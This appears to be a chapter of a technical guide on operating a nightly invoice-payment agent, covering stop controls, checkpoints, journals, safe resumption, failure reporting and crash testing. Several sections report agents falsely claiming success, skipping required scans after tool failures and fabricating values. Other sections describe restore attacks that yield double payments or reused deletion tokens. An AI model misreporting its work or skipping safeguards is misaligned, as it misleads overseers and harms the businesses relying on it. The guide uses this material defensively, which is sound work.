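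The owner should decide in advance, for each tool, whether a stop waits for a running call to finish and for how long, so that a manager woken at 2 a.m. doesn't have to work out which of the agent's commands are safe to interrupt. The manager should also have a second button that kills everything, in case the harness doesn't respond to the ordinary stop button.

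## Resuming after a stop or crash

Suppose the machine that runs the invoice job loses power at 02:04:07, two seconds after the harness sent payment seven. Six suppliers have their money, the outcome of payment seven is unknown, and the harness never sent the last three requests. When the machine restarts at 02:20, the harness could continue the old run, start a new one or leave the rest for a person. Continuing is safe only if the state it restores still matches what has happened outside the harness.

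### Three kinds of state

A run has state in three places. The agent's history contains its instructions, the model's answers and the tool results. Its working environment consists of files, such as the invoices in the temporary folder, and running programs. The outside world includes everything the harness can't restore, such as the accounting system and the finance team's inbox.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a run's state from which the run can resume. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve systems that save and restore agents. The five they describe in detail differ in how much they restore.

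| System | What a restore brings back | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI | History, intermediate results and progress | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Hermes | Project files, minus the latest turn of the conversation | Running programs, outside services |
| Cline | Project files, task history or both, as the user chooses | Running programs, outside services |
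| E2B | A whole sandbox, including files, memory and running programs | Outside services |

Restoring one part without the others can produce a combination that never existed. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the clean files and records that they passed. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the agent's later history, the agent may release the malware as verified. Similarly, the invoice agent's history might contain "invoice 4417 matches its order" while the restored folder holds an earlier version of the invoice with a different total.

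### What a checkpoint costs and restores

A checkpoint saved halfway through a tool call would capture half-finished work. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, therefore save an agent's sandbox between turns. Their system, Crab, works as follows:

1. When the agent has finished its tool calls and sends its next request to the model, Crab forwards the request and treats the turn as complete.
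2. Crab checks which files have changed since the last checkpoint and which programs have started, ended or changed their memory.
3. While the model works on its answer, Crab saves the parts that changed.
4. If the answer arrives before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds it back until the saving is done.

To test recovery, the researchers recorded 100 successful runs for each of three agents and replayed each one with a crash at a random point. The table shows how often the task still succeeded.

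| What the recovery restored | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| History and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| History, files and programs, with Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing, because the task started over | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files is enough for code repairs, where the result is a changed file, but many command-line tasks depend on a program that keeps running in the background. When recorded answers are replayed, the agent can't notice and repair missing state. In a smaller test of 50 tasks with a live model, restoring only the history succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 6% in replay. Restoring both history and files succeeded 34% of the time with the live model, compared with 48% in replay, because some of the agent's repairs caused new problems.

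Crab added little time. With 16 sandboxes on one machine, a typical Claude Code task took 107 seconds without a crash, 108 seconds when it crashed and resumed with Crab, and 160 seconds when it crashed and had to start over. Saving everything after every turn was just as fast with 16 sandboxes. With 96 sandboxes competing for the same disks, a task took 476 seconds when everything was saved and 127 seconds with Crab, which found nothing to save in 87% of Claude Code's turns. Someone who runs a single nightly job can therefore save everything after every turn and doesn't need to select what to save.

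Crab restores only the sandbox. In one set-up, where the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab also reruns any command that the crash interrupted. Rerunning is safe for a command that edits files, because the restore has removed its partial results, but not for one that has sent a payment request.

Owners should also check that their agents are saving checkpoints. Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a checkpoint every few turns, and a retry after a crash starts from the latest complete one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in the documentation for its related tool Hawk that an agent without checkpoint support saves none, even if checkpointing is turned on.

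In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use checkpoints for agents that get stuck rather than crash. The agent chooses an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores its history and project files to that point and adds a note about what went wrong. They tested the system on 82 long engineering assignments with GPT-5.4, then removed one part of it at a time.

| Method | Assignments completed |
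|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind history and files, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the history | 65.9% |
| Rewind without a note | 51.2% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound its history but not its files did worse than one that never rewound. Its history no longer included the changes it had made, but those changes were still in the files. The invoice agent would be in the same position if it were restored to a point before the first payment, except that no tool can restore the accounting system to match.

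These results depend on an automatic checker that reported the first unmet requirement to the agent after every submission. Few overnight jobs have such a checker. Zhuang and colleagues note that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

### Journals and replay

A checkpoint doesn't include anything that happened after it. To cover that gap, the harness can keep a *journal*, a record of each call that it updates as the run proceeds. For payment seven, the harness would:

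1. save the exact request, including its idempotency key, and mark it "requested";
2. send the request;
3. save the reply and mark the payment "confirmed" or "refused".

If the machine crashes after the first step, the entry is still marked "requested" at the restart, so the harness can detect that the outcome is unknown. If the harness wrote the entry only after receiving the reply, a crash between sending the request and writing the entry would leave no record of the payment.

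A journal is enough to rebuild a run of fixed code, because the program makes the same calls with the same contents every time. The program restarts from its first line, and the harness returns the saved reply for each call the journal lists as completed, without executing it again. The program then continues from its first unfinished call.

After a restart, a model might not repeat its earlier requests exactly, because it writes them anew each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that requests can change even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because rounding in graphics chips can vary between runs. If a request has changed, the harness finds no matching journal entry and sends it as a new one.

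The harness can avoid this by recording the model's answers as well as the tool results. Crab and AgentRewind reuse recorded answers for completed steps instead of asking the model again. For payments, the harness should save each answer before it carries out any call in it. If the invoice agent asked for all ten payments in one answer, the restarted harness would have the remaining requests word for word.

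Owners can't assume that a framework will skip completed work when it resumes a run. Frameworks document incompatible rules for handling that work, and *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that LangGraph 1.2.9 and CrewAI 1.15.2 can repeat it after a crash or restore.

The journal must also stay outside the checkpoint, because restoring an old copy would erase the records of the latest payments. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for a record that the agent can't modify, since a restore can't undo a request already sent. The run's counters must stay outside the checkpoint too. If a restore reset the number of payments or the money spent, a run that kept crashing would get a new allowance each time.

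### How a restored agent pays twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks and products for ACRFence and found reports of problems with tool calls in all of them. LangGraph reran tools on resuming, CrewAI sent duplicate emails, and retries in n8n, a workflow tool, repeated charges to customers. None of the twelve guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey collected complaints and warnings, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. Some of the reports, such as those of repeated calls after a user grants permission, don't involve a restore.

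The researchers then reproduced a double payment using a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent generates a random reference, transfers $500 to a payee and asks the payee's service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent generates a new reference. The bank recognises duplicates only by their reference, so it pays another $500. A dishonest payee could deliberately cause the crash again and again to collect more payments.

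All ten trials with a restore produced a double payment, compared with none of ten without one. This result follows largely from the set-up, because two random references almost never match. The trials show that a restore can erase the reference an agent used, but they don't measure how often an agent would change a meaningful one. A reference built from an invoice number would have prevented the double payments.

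A restore can also bring back used permissions. Suppose a manager approves one deletion of customer data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of using it, so the employee can have it delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only the token's signature, but failed whenever the service kept its own list of used tokens. For the invoice job, an approval for one $7,200 bill should therefore name that invoice, and the accounting system should record its use.

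ACRFence is a proposed check between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible call, and after a restore a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the intent is the same and only details such as the reference differ, ACRFence would return the old reply without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount has changed, it would block the call until somebody explicitly starts a separate branch of the run. It would also warn the agent before any call that would reuse a spent credential.

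Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested the attacks but haven't built or tested ACRFence. They acknowledge that the model comparing calls could misjudge one or be manipulated. Two $900 invoices from one supplier can look like a single payment repeated, so a mistake could leave an invoice unpaid or pay it twice. The invoice job doesn't need a model for this, because fixed code can compare invoice numbers.

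### Harm that isn't a repeated call

A program that catches every repeated payment can still miss other damage. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) looked for this in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment applications. A block of code might add a product to a cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again. It faces the same half-finished work as it would after a restart, even though no machine has crashed.

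The researchers sampled 200 such failures, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. They replayed each run and compared copies of the databases from before the failure, just after it, and at the end of the run. They confirmed that 145 of the failed blocks had changed something, and in 143 of these they could determine whether the agent's later actions did harm. They counted an action as harmful if it made a change that the task didn't allow.

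Thirty of the 143 recoveries were harmful, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end. The rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%) when weighted to match the full collection, in which older models dominate. It was 14.6% for the later models alone, but nearly all of those cases came from one model, gpt-oss-20b. Almost all confirmed cases also involved the shopping application, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would do harm. It also doesn't show that the failure caused all the damage, because an agent can order the wrong product without any earlier error.

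Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an earlier effect, such as adding the same item again. Four destroyed something that existed before the failure, for example by emptying the user's cart. The other six made a new but wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

Trofimov and Novikov then tested a simple alarm triggered by repeated calls right after a failure. When it went off, it was right 91% of the time. It caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of the 51 harmful recoveries, some of which couldn't be confirmed from the databases. Of the 30 it missed, 23 were deletions or wrong changes, which involve no repetition. The other seven were duplications that came later or used a different call.

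In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, requiring the model to label each action with an identifier didn't clearly reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new label on the second attempt. Labels computed from a call's contents would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But they would also have matched necessary writes in 30 cases, for instance when the agent had cleared a cart and needed to add the same product again.

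An invoice number avoids both problems because it identifies the debt rather than the wording of the request. But it can't stop a resumed agent from paying the wrong invoice for the first time. To prevent that, the harness needs a list of the remaining work, based on the journal and the accounting system, and should refuse any payment that isn't on it. During recovery, the agent should still not be allowed to change supplier records or cancel earlier payments, even as cleanup.

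### Recovery routes that skip a check

An agent may also reach the right result by skipping a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making protective services fail partway through a task. For example, an agent had to scan a file before uploading it, and the scanner stopped working. The agent could find another scanner, give up or upload the file unscanned.

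In tests of seven models on twelve kinds of task, agents dropped a required protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs where researchers aimed faults at the protective service. They did so in 9 of 247 runs with faults at random points, partly because random faults hit that service less often. In 39 of the 50 runs where agents dropped the protection, they still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have shown nothing wrong. The models differed greatly, and DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs.

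Agents skipped a required protection even when nothing failed, in 84 of 251 such runs. In a second experiment, agents continued with unprotected actions in 68 runs even after a tool correctly reported that the verification had failed.

The researchers' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the requirement to the action. Before a file leaves the system, ARGUS checks for a successful scan of that exact version, whichever tool the agent uses to send it. In a separate experiment with four models, agents lost a protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it.

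When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with a plain refusal from ARGUS and 21 of 33 when the refusal included an explanation of how to meet the requirement. Such an explanation would be useful in the invoice job, provided it can't suggest a way around the rule. If the order database is down after the restart, the payment tool should block the payment and return an instruction to leave the invoice for later.

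Permissions can also change during the interruption. Ma and colleagues ran 112 scripted cases, including payments, in which the permission for an action expired, changed or became impossible to check before the action happened. Relying on the permission from the start of the session let all 112 actions through, while checking it again immediately before each action blocked them all. The cases were local simulations without a model, so they show that the check works but don't measure how quickly a real company's systems would pass on a change in permissions.

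### The invoice job after payment six

At 02:20 the machine is running again. Suppose the agent had requested all ten payments in one answer, and the harness had saved that answer before sending any of the payments.

**Reloading the journal.** The harness first makes sure that no other process is working on this run, because two restarted copies could both send payment eight. It then reads why the run ended. It can continue after a power failure, but not if the finance manager pressed "Stop", because an automatic restart would override her decision. The harness keeps the original time limit and counters, so it has used seven of the night's ten payments and has nine minutes left until 02:29, the latest time it may request a payment.

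**Reconcile it with the accounting system.** The harness looks up all ten invoices, including those that the journal lists as paid.

| Payments | In the journal | In the accounting system | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to six | Confirmed | Paid | None |
| Seven | Requested, no reply | No payment visible | Resend the saved request with its original key, or leave it as unknown |
| Eight to ten | Written by the model, never sent | Unpaid | Check again, then send |

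The earlier rules for unknown outcomes apply to payment seven. If they don't allow the harness to resend the request, invoice seven stays blocked and the harness continues with the remaining invoices.

The two records may also disagree. The journal might list payment four as confirmed while the accounting system has no record of it, or the accounting system might show a payment that the journal lacks. The harness should then stop sending payments, because either the journal is incomplete or somebody else has been paying the same invoices.

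**The harness rechecks permissions and old data before resuming.** It tests its token with a harmless read request. For payments eight to ten, it fetches the invoices and orders again and confirms that the supplier is still approved, the order still exists and the amounts match. Little is likely to have changed in 16 minutes, but if the machine had come back at 10:00, a clerk might already have paid invoice eight by hand, and the agent's history would still show it as unpaid. If an order has changed, the harness discards the earlier match and any approval that depended on it.

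Fixed code finishes the run without the model. It sends payments eight to ten exactly as the journal contains them, recording each one before and after sending it. It then writes the summary from the accounting system's replies. The summary mentions the interruption and, if the outcome of payment seven is still unknown, lists that payment separately.

### Resume, restart or leave it to a person

The steps above are simple because the agent had already requested every payment. If it had requested one payment per answer, the harness would need the model to request the last three. The harness could restore the old history or open a new session that lists only the invoices still safe to pay.

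Restoring the history can cost more than starting again. The old session needs five more answers, and the harness sends the long history for each one. At the token sizes from the section on limits, that takes 350,000 input tokens, or $1.05 at the example price. A new session for three invoices needs twelve answers, but its history is short, so it takes only 252,000 input tokens, or about 76 cents. This job therefore needs the journal, but a checkpoint of the conversation is hardly worth keeping.

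Other jobs lose more work when they restart. An agent that has spent three hours building and testing software would have to repeat that work. In the AgentRewind study, one agent had to repair a software library and then produce a catalogue without altering certain damaged files. It restarted 26 times and never met all the requirements. Each restart recovered the files but discarded the finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the point just before it began the catalogue and succeeded.

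| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Resume the old run | The cause was external, such as a power failure; the harness can restore everything the next step needs; and repeating the work would be expensive |
| Start a new run | The run has only read data, or the journal and the services prevent repeated writes; or its history contains something the agent shouldn't see again |
| Leave it to a person | A person stopped the run, the records disagree, a required check is unavailable, or an unknown outcome blocks the remaining work |

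What the history contains matters as much as the cost. If the agent stopped because it had looped for fifty steps or obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice, resuming from a checkpoint puts that text back in its context. In such cases, it is better to start a new session with a short note, as suggested for retries, and the harness should set the suspicious invoice aside so that the new agent doesn't read it.

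*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) recommends going back to an earlier checkpoint only if changing the run's state can remove the obstacle. Going back might help an agent that has corrupted its own files, but it can't restore a revoked token or an accounting system that is down. The paper's system also shows how many times the agent has already returned to each checkpoint without success. Using the same count, the invoice job's harness could stop after one failed resume, keep the journal and leave the remaining invoices for the clerk.

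## Reporting failed, missed and falsely successful runs

Leaving invoices for a clerk works only if the clerk finds out about them. An ordinary error alert often won't help, because it fires when a run's record shows a failure, and a run can go wrong without producing an error.

### What the run states mean

Anthropic sorts finished runs into three states and Solace into five. The table shows how each would record eight problems that can occur overnight.

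| What happened | Anthropic | Solace | Does an error alert fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run failed with an error | Failed | Failed | Yes |
| The run timed out | No separate state | Timeout | Only if it covers timeouts |
| Somebody cancelled the run | Cancelled | Cancelled | No |
| The scheduler skipped the run | No state for this | Skipped | No |
| The agent is waiting for an answer | Not finished | Failed | Only in Solace |
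| The scheduler was down | Nothing | Nothing until it restarts | No |
| The run ended without useful work | Succeeded | Completed | No |
| The run did the work wrongly | Succeeded | Completed | No |

In Anthropic's run history, a failed run is marked "Error" and a successful one has no mark, so a run in which the agent couldn't reach the accounting system can look the same as a successful one. The owner can ask Claude why a task did nothing, and Claude will read the run's log, but the owner has to suspect a problem first. Kindo's *Scheduled Agents*, the guide to another agent platform, advises owners to review the run history regularly for failed or unusually long runs.

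Solace's separate timeout state is useful because its message shows whether time ran out before or after the agent received the task. If the agent never received the invoice job, it can't have paid anybody and another run is safe, but if it did receive the job, some payments may have gone through.

Solace also ends a run as soon as the agent asks a question, because nobody is there to answer. For a nightly job, an immediate failure notice is usually more useful than a session that waits unnoticed until morning.

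Solace notifies the owner when a run completes, fails or times out, but its list of notices doesn't include skipped runs. If the invoice agent were offline every night, the history would fill with skipped runs, but the owner might not be notified. If the agent wrongly reported success, the owner would receive a notice with "completed" in its title and the agent's incorrect account in the text.

### How often agents falsely claim success

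*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. The eight models failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of them (36%). The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it. Advani classified the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

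The owner of a job needs to know how often a report of success is wrong. Suppose a job fails with probability *f*, and the agent claims success in a share *s* of the failures. If it also reports every real success, the share of success reports that are false is

*fs* / (1 − *f* + *fs*).

This gives about 7% for Advani's data. If the invoice job failed one night in 20 and the agent claimed success on half of those nights, about 2.6% of its success reports would be false, or about nine a year.

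In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review folders of files. The files fitted within every model's context, but in 68% of the runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put nine models under pressure, such as usage quotas or conflicting orders, during simulated everyday tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota in a mail clean-up, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

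*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from real sessions with developers. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots. In one part of *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents modified other agents. The researchers then compared the modified agents' claims with logs of what those agents had done.

| Study | Sample | False or misleading reports |
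|---|---|---|
| Advani | 9,876 customer-service runs | 36% of failed runs, 6% of all runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | 80% of incomplete reviews, 55% of all runs |
| *AgentDecept* | 477 tasks for each of nine models | 0% to 25% of judged runs, depending on the model |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real coding sessions | 37% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim |
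| *CodeActionBench* | 75 attempts for each of three set-ups | 15% to 34% of failed attempts |
| *AgentSWE* | 33 runs that delivered a modified agent | 13 runs |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues count any false or unsupported statement about the work, including a wrong number in an otherwise accurate report. Smyth and colleagues count reports that leave out the gap as well as those that deny it. They also made their tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

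The same model can score very differently on two tests. Claude Opus 5 had no misleading reports in 472 judged runs of *AgentDecept*, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 file-review runs by Smyth and colleagues. One possible reason is that the quotas and broken files in *AgentDecept* give the agent an obvious problem to report, whereas an agent reviewing files can stop reading early. The studies also used different definitions and language models as judges. A low rate of misleading reports on one benchmark is therefore not a good reason to trust a model's reports on another job.

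Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. In two other parts of *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but a harness can reasonably act on an admission of failure at once and check a claim of success before acting on it.

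How a tool fails also affects what the agent reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool results with no usable answer. When the result was marked as an error, the model never gave a dishonest response. When it was marked "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45% of responses were dishonest, meaning they presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for not answering. Requiring a line with "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer cut the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. The invoice job could use such a line, and its harness should turn empty or malformed replies from the accounting system into explicit errors.

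### Asking another model to check

A second model can check the transcript for false claims, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Advani measured how well five models, acting as judges, separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge scored 0.64, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of success.

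Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes in its test runs if it flagged 10% of those runs.

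Newer models may also be better judges than the ones Advani tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the agent's records, using a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they only asked the same model to find such claims, it found 60%. A detector like this could help with jobs whose results are hard to check by rule, such as written reports, but for the invoice job, fixed code can check the payments directly.

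### The missed-run alarm

Healthchecks, an open-source monitoring service, can detect missed runs without receiving an error message. It gives each job a web address, and the job sends a request there (a "ping") when it completes. If the ping doesn't arrive on time, Healthchecks alerts the owner. Because a missing ping triggers the alert, this works even if the job's machine has lost power or the scheduler isn't running.

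What a ping proves depends on what has to happen before it is sent.

| When the ping goes out | What it proves |
|---|---|
| The run starts | The scheduler and the machine were working |
| The harness exits without an error | The program ended normally |
| The agent decides that it has finished | The model judged the work complete |
| A separate program has checked the result | The accounting system contained the expected payments |

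A start ping is still a useful addition to a success ping. According to Healthchecks' *Measuring Script Run Time*, the service raises an alert if a job sends a start ping but no success ping within a set grace time. The owner can then tell a stuck run from one that never started. But if the start ping were the only one, a run that crashed a minute later would look fine.

A ping sent when the agent submits its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,750 coding runs in which one model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its submissions passed an outside check.

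Asking the agent to test its work before it sends the ping helps less than one might expect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long series of coding requests and found that agents test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for. At the twentieth request, the models passed the tests for that request in 84% to 94% of the series, but 29% to 55% of the series contained a failure in earlier work. Similarly, an invoice agent could overlook one of ten invoices, confirm the nine payments it made and send the ping.

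An agent can also finish the work without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around and handle objects, one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but didn't report success in 201 of them. If the ping depended on such an agent, the owner would get many false alarms.

### The check for the invoice job

Before the agent starts, fixed code saves a list of the night's invoices from the accounting system, with their numbers, suppliers and amounts. After the run, a separate program fetches every payment request that the job has created since 02:00. It sends the ping only if all of these conditions hold:

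1. The saved list contains ten invoices.
2. The accounting system contains exactly ten payment requests from this run.
3. Each request is for a different invoice on the list.
4. The total of the requests equals the total of the invoices.
5. Each request has the right supplier and amount.

The next table shows why the counts and totals aren't enough by themselves.

| Mistake | Ten requests? | Ten different invoices? | Equal totals? |
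|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips an invoice | No | No | No |
| It pays one $900 invoice twice and skips another $900 invoice | Yes | No | Yes |
| It requests $1,520 instead of $1,250 | Yes | Yes | No |
| It requests $1,520 instead of $1,250, and $630 instead of $900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only comparing individual amounts catches the last mistake, because the two errors cancel out. The amounts on the saved list must not come from the agent, or the program would compare a misread number with itself. If the accounting system stores only the invoice documents, the program can compare the payments with the orders and leave any difference for a person to review.

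The program also has to check the right night's payments. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new version of some software as "deployed and healthy" when the health check had shown an older version. A program that looked for any ten recent payments could make the same mistake by counting the previous night's.

The first condition covers a failure before the run. If the system that imports invoices breaks, the list is empty, and zero payments match zero invoices. The condition also triggers an unnecessary alert on a night when fewer than ten invoices really did arrive.

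A bill waiting for the manager's approval isn't an error, so the program can count it as accounted for if it appears in the approval queue. It can then send the ping with a notice that one payment needs a decision. A payment with an unknown outcome should block the ping. The program should report any mismatch directly instead of waiting for the alarm to go off.

Sometimes the program can't reach the accounting system. The invoice job's notice should then describe the agent's claim as unconfirmed instead of false, so that no clerk pays the invoices again by hand. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did the same in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, where they reran a benchmark's own grading code on agents' saved work. If they couldn't rerun the grader, they marked the agent's claim as unconfirmed.

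The alarm has to allow time for the job's normal recovery. If the scheduler relaunches the job at 03:00, the second run would end by 03:35, so the ping could be due at 03:45. Only the checking program should have the ping address, since an agent that had it could send a success signal itself.

Few jobs have results this easy to check. If an agent labels new bug reports, code can confirm that every report has a label but not that the label is right. A person could read a small random sample each week, which would reveal frequent mistakes but miss most rare ones.

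### What a useful notice contains

If the accounting system goes down while the harness is waiting for a reply about payment seven, the notice should give the finance team enough information to act without reading the transcript.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Job and outcome | Nightly invoice run, failed at 02:09 because the accounting system was unavailable |
| Last confirmed step | Payment six, at 02:04 |
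| Committed side effects | Six payments, $6,480 in total |
| Uncertain side effects | $1,250 for invoice 4417, which may still go through, so nobody should pay it by hand |
| Work not attempted | Three invoices |
| Pending retry | 03:00, for those three invoices only |
| How to stop it | A link to the stop control |

As with the summary email, fixed code should write this notice, because a model can reach the right conclusion and still get the details wrong. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts. The agent's own explanation can go at the bottom, labelled as such, because it may help whoever investigates.

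Wrong reports take time to clear up. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages, and the agent worked for an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). Those developers were already in a session with the agent, whereas a clerk who discovers the problem at 09:00 would first have to find out what the agent had been doing.

The notice should go to a named person and a deputy, because everyone reading a shared inbox can assume somebody else is handling the problem. Solace notifies the task's owner, and its creator if that is someone else. Anthropic's scheduled tasks belong to one person's account and aren't shared with teammates. If that person is on holiday, a colleague may be unable to open the failed run, so the notice has to contain the important facts.

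A failure alert also needs a route that doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent's email tool has failed, the agent can't report that failure by email. The checking program should run on another machine and use a different messaging service, such as text messages, with a separate credential. If that program fails too, the monitoring service won't receive its ping and will send its own alert. That alert shouldn't go through the company's mail server either, in case the server has failed.

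### Keeping alerts rare enough to read

A prompt alert can prevent further harm, but people who receive too many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off. Solace's documentation describes a single setting that turns off notices about scheduled tasks. An owner tired of reading "completed" every morning could use it and lose the failure notices too. Successful runs don't need a notice if an alarm goes off when a run is missed. The finance team can keep the nightly summary as a record without relying on somebody to notice when it is missing.

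When Advani set the classifier to flag 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. At that rate, a company with 200 nightly jobs would have to investigate about 20 runs every morning, ten of them unnecessarily. Checking the results exactly, where possible, should produce far fewer false alarms.

How quickly an alert should go out depends on the harm a delay could cause. An eleventh payment or a payment to an unknown supplier justifies waking the manager, since the bank may still be able to stop it. Three unpaid invoices can usually wait until 09:00. If a retry is due at 03:00, the harness can wait until it ends and send one message about both attempts.

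Repeated failures with the same cause should share one notice. When a task has used up its budget, Solace sends a notice for the first blocked run and none for later ones until the budget allows runs again. This prevents identical messages, but an owner who misses the first one may not hear about the problem for days. The monitoring system should therefore send a reminder if nobody has acknowledged the notice, and contact another person if the failure continues.

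If the invoice job fails one night, the clerk could get a message at 09:00. After a second failure in a row, the finance manager could get a phone call, and a third could also suspend the schedule. If an expired token stops five jobs on the same night, one notice can list all five. A notice about duplicate payments should always list each payment, because somebody has to recover each one.

The notice shouldn't close automatically when the next night's run succeeds. That run may have paid its own ten invoices but left the previous night's three unpaid, so the notice should stay open until the checking program finds those three payments too.

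## Testing that stopping and resuming work

The invoice job may run for months before anybody presses its stop button or a crash forces it to resume, and a fault in either routine could stay hidden until then. The finance team can find such faults earlier by interrupting the job on purpose and checking four things:

1. After a stop, no further side effect begins.
2. After a resume, each required side effect exists exactly once.
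3. The resumed run has the same permissions as before, and approvals it has already used stay used.
4. The right person received an accurate notice.

Testers have to check the first two points against the effect ledger because the agent's report isn't reliable evidence. When Li tested agents on actions with unknown outcomes, the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

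The first condition uses the word "begins" because a payment the harness has already sent may still go through. The ledger therefore has to record both when the harness sent each request and when the request took effect, and the test has to keep checking for late effects after the run ends. The test also needs some runs without a stop, because a control that blocked every payment would otherwise pass. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan checked for overblocking by running customer-service tasks through the external gate described earlier, and the gate refused no legitimate writes.

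The invoice job has two exceptions to the second condition. The summary email may arrive twice, and a payment may stay "unknown" as long as the harness blocks the corresponding invoice and tells the clerk.

For the third condition, Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to a supplier and then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval. Software that checks only the restored workspace may request the approval again or pay a second supplier. Zheng and colleagues prove that even a complete list of calls and approvals isn't enough to prevent this unless it links each call to the action it refers to. This is another reason for each approval in the invoice job to name its invoice.

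### Interrupting each of the eleven writes

The test kills the harness at three points around each of the ten payment requests and the summary email, which gives 33 interruption points. The table shows the three points for one payment.

| When the harness dies | Its journal | The accounting system | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the request | "Requested" | No payment | The harness sends the payment |
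| After it sends the request, before the reply | "Requested" | Usually one payment | It confirms the payment, or resends it with the original key |
| After the reply, before it saves the reply | "Requested" | One payment | It confirms the payment |

The journal entry is the same in all three rows, so the restarted harness can only find the difference in the accounting system.

Killing the process at a guessed time would often miss the intended point. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, the test program waits for a recorded event before it kills the process. The invoice test can do the same if the accounting system holds back its reply and signals the test program. For the other two points, the harness needs a pause that only the test can switch on.

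With 20 repeats at each point, the test takes 660 runs and involves 6,600 payments, so it can't use the real accounting system. It needs a *test double*, which responds like the real service but moves no money. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a similar setup in which a live model chooses tools and writes their arguments, while the tools run locally with deliberate faults.

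The test double should run separately from the harness, so that killing the harness doesn't destroy the ledger. It also has to copy the real service's inconvenient behavior. If the real service deletes idempotency keys after 24 hours and the double keeps them forever, a retry after 24 hours will pass the test but pay a supplier twice in production. If the vendor offers a test environment, the team can compare the double's replies with that environment's.

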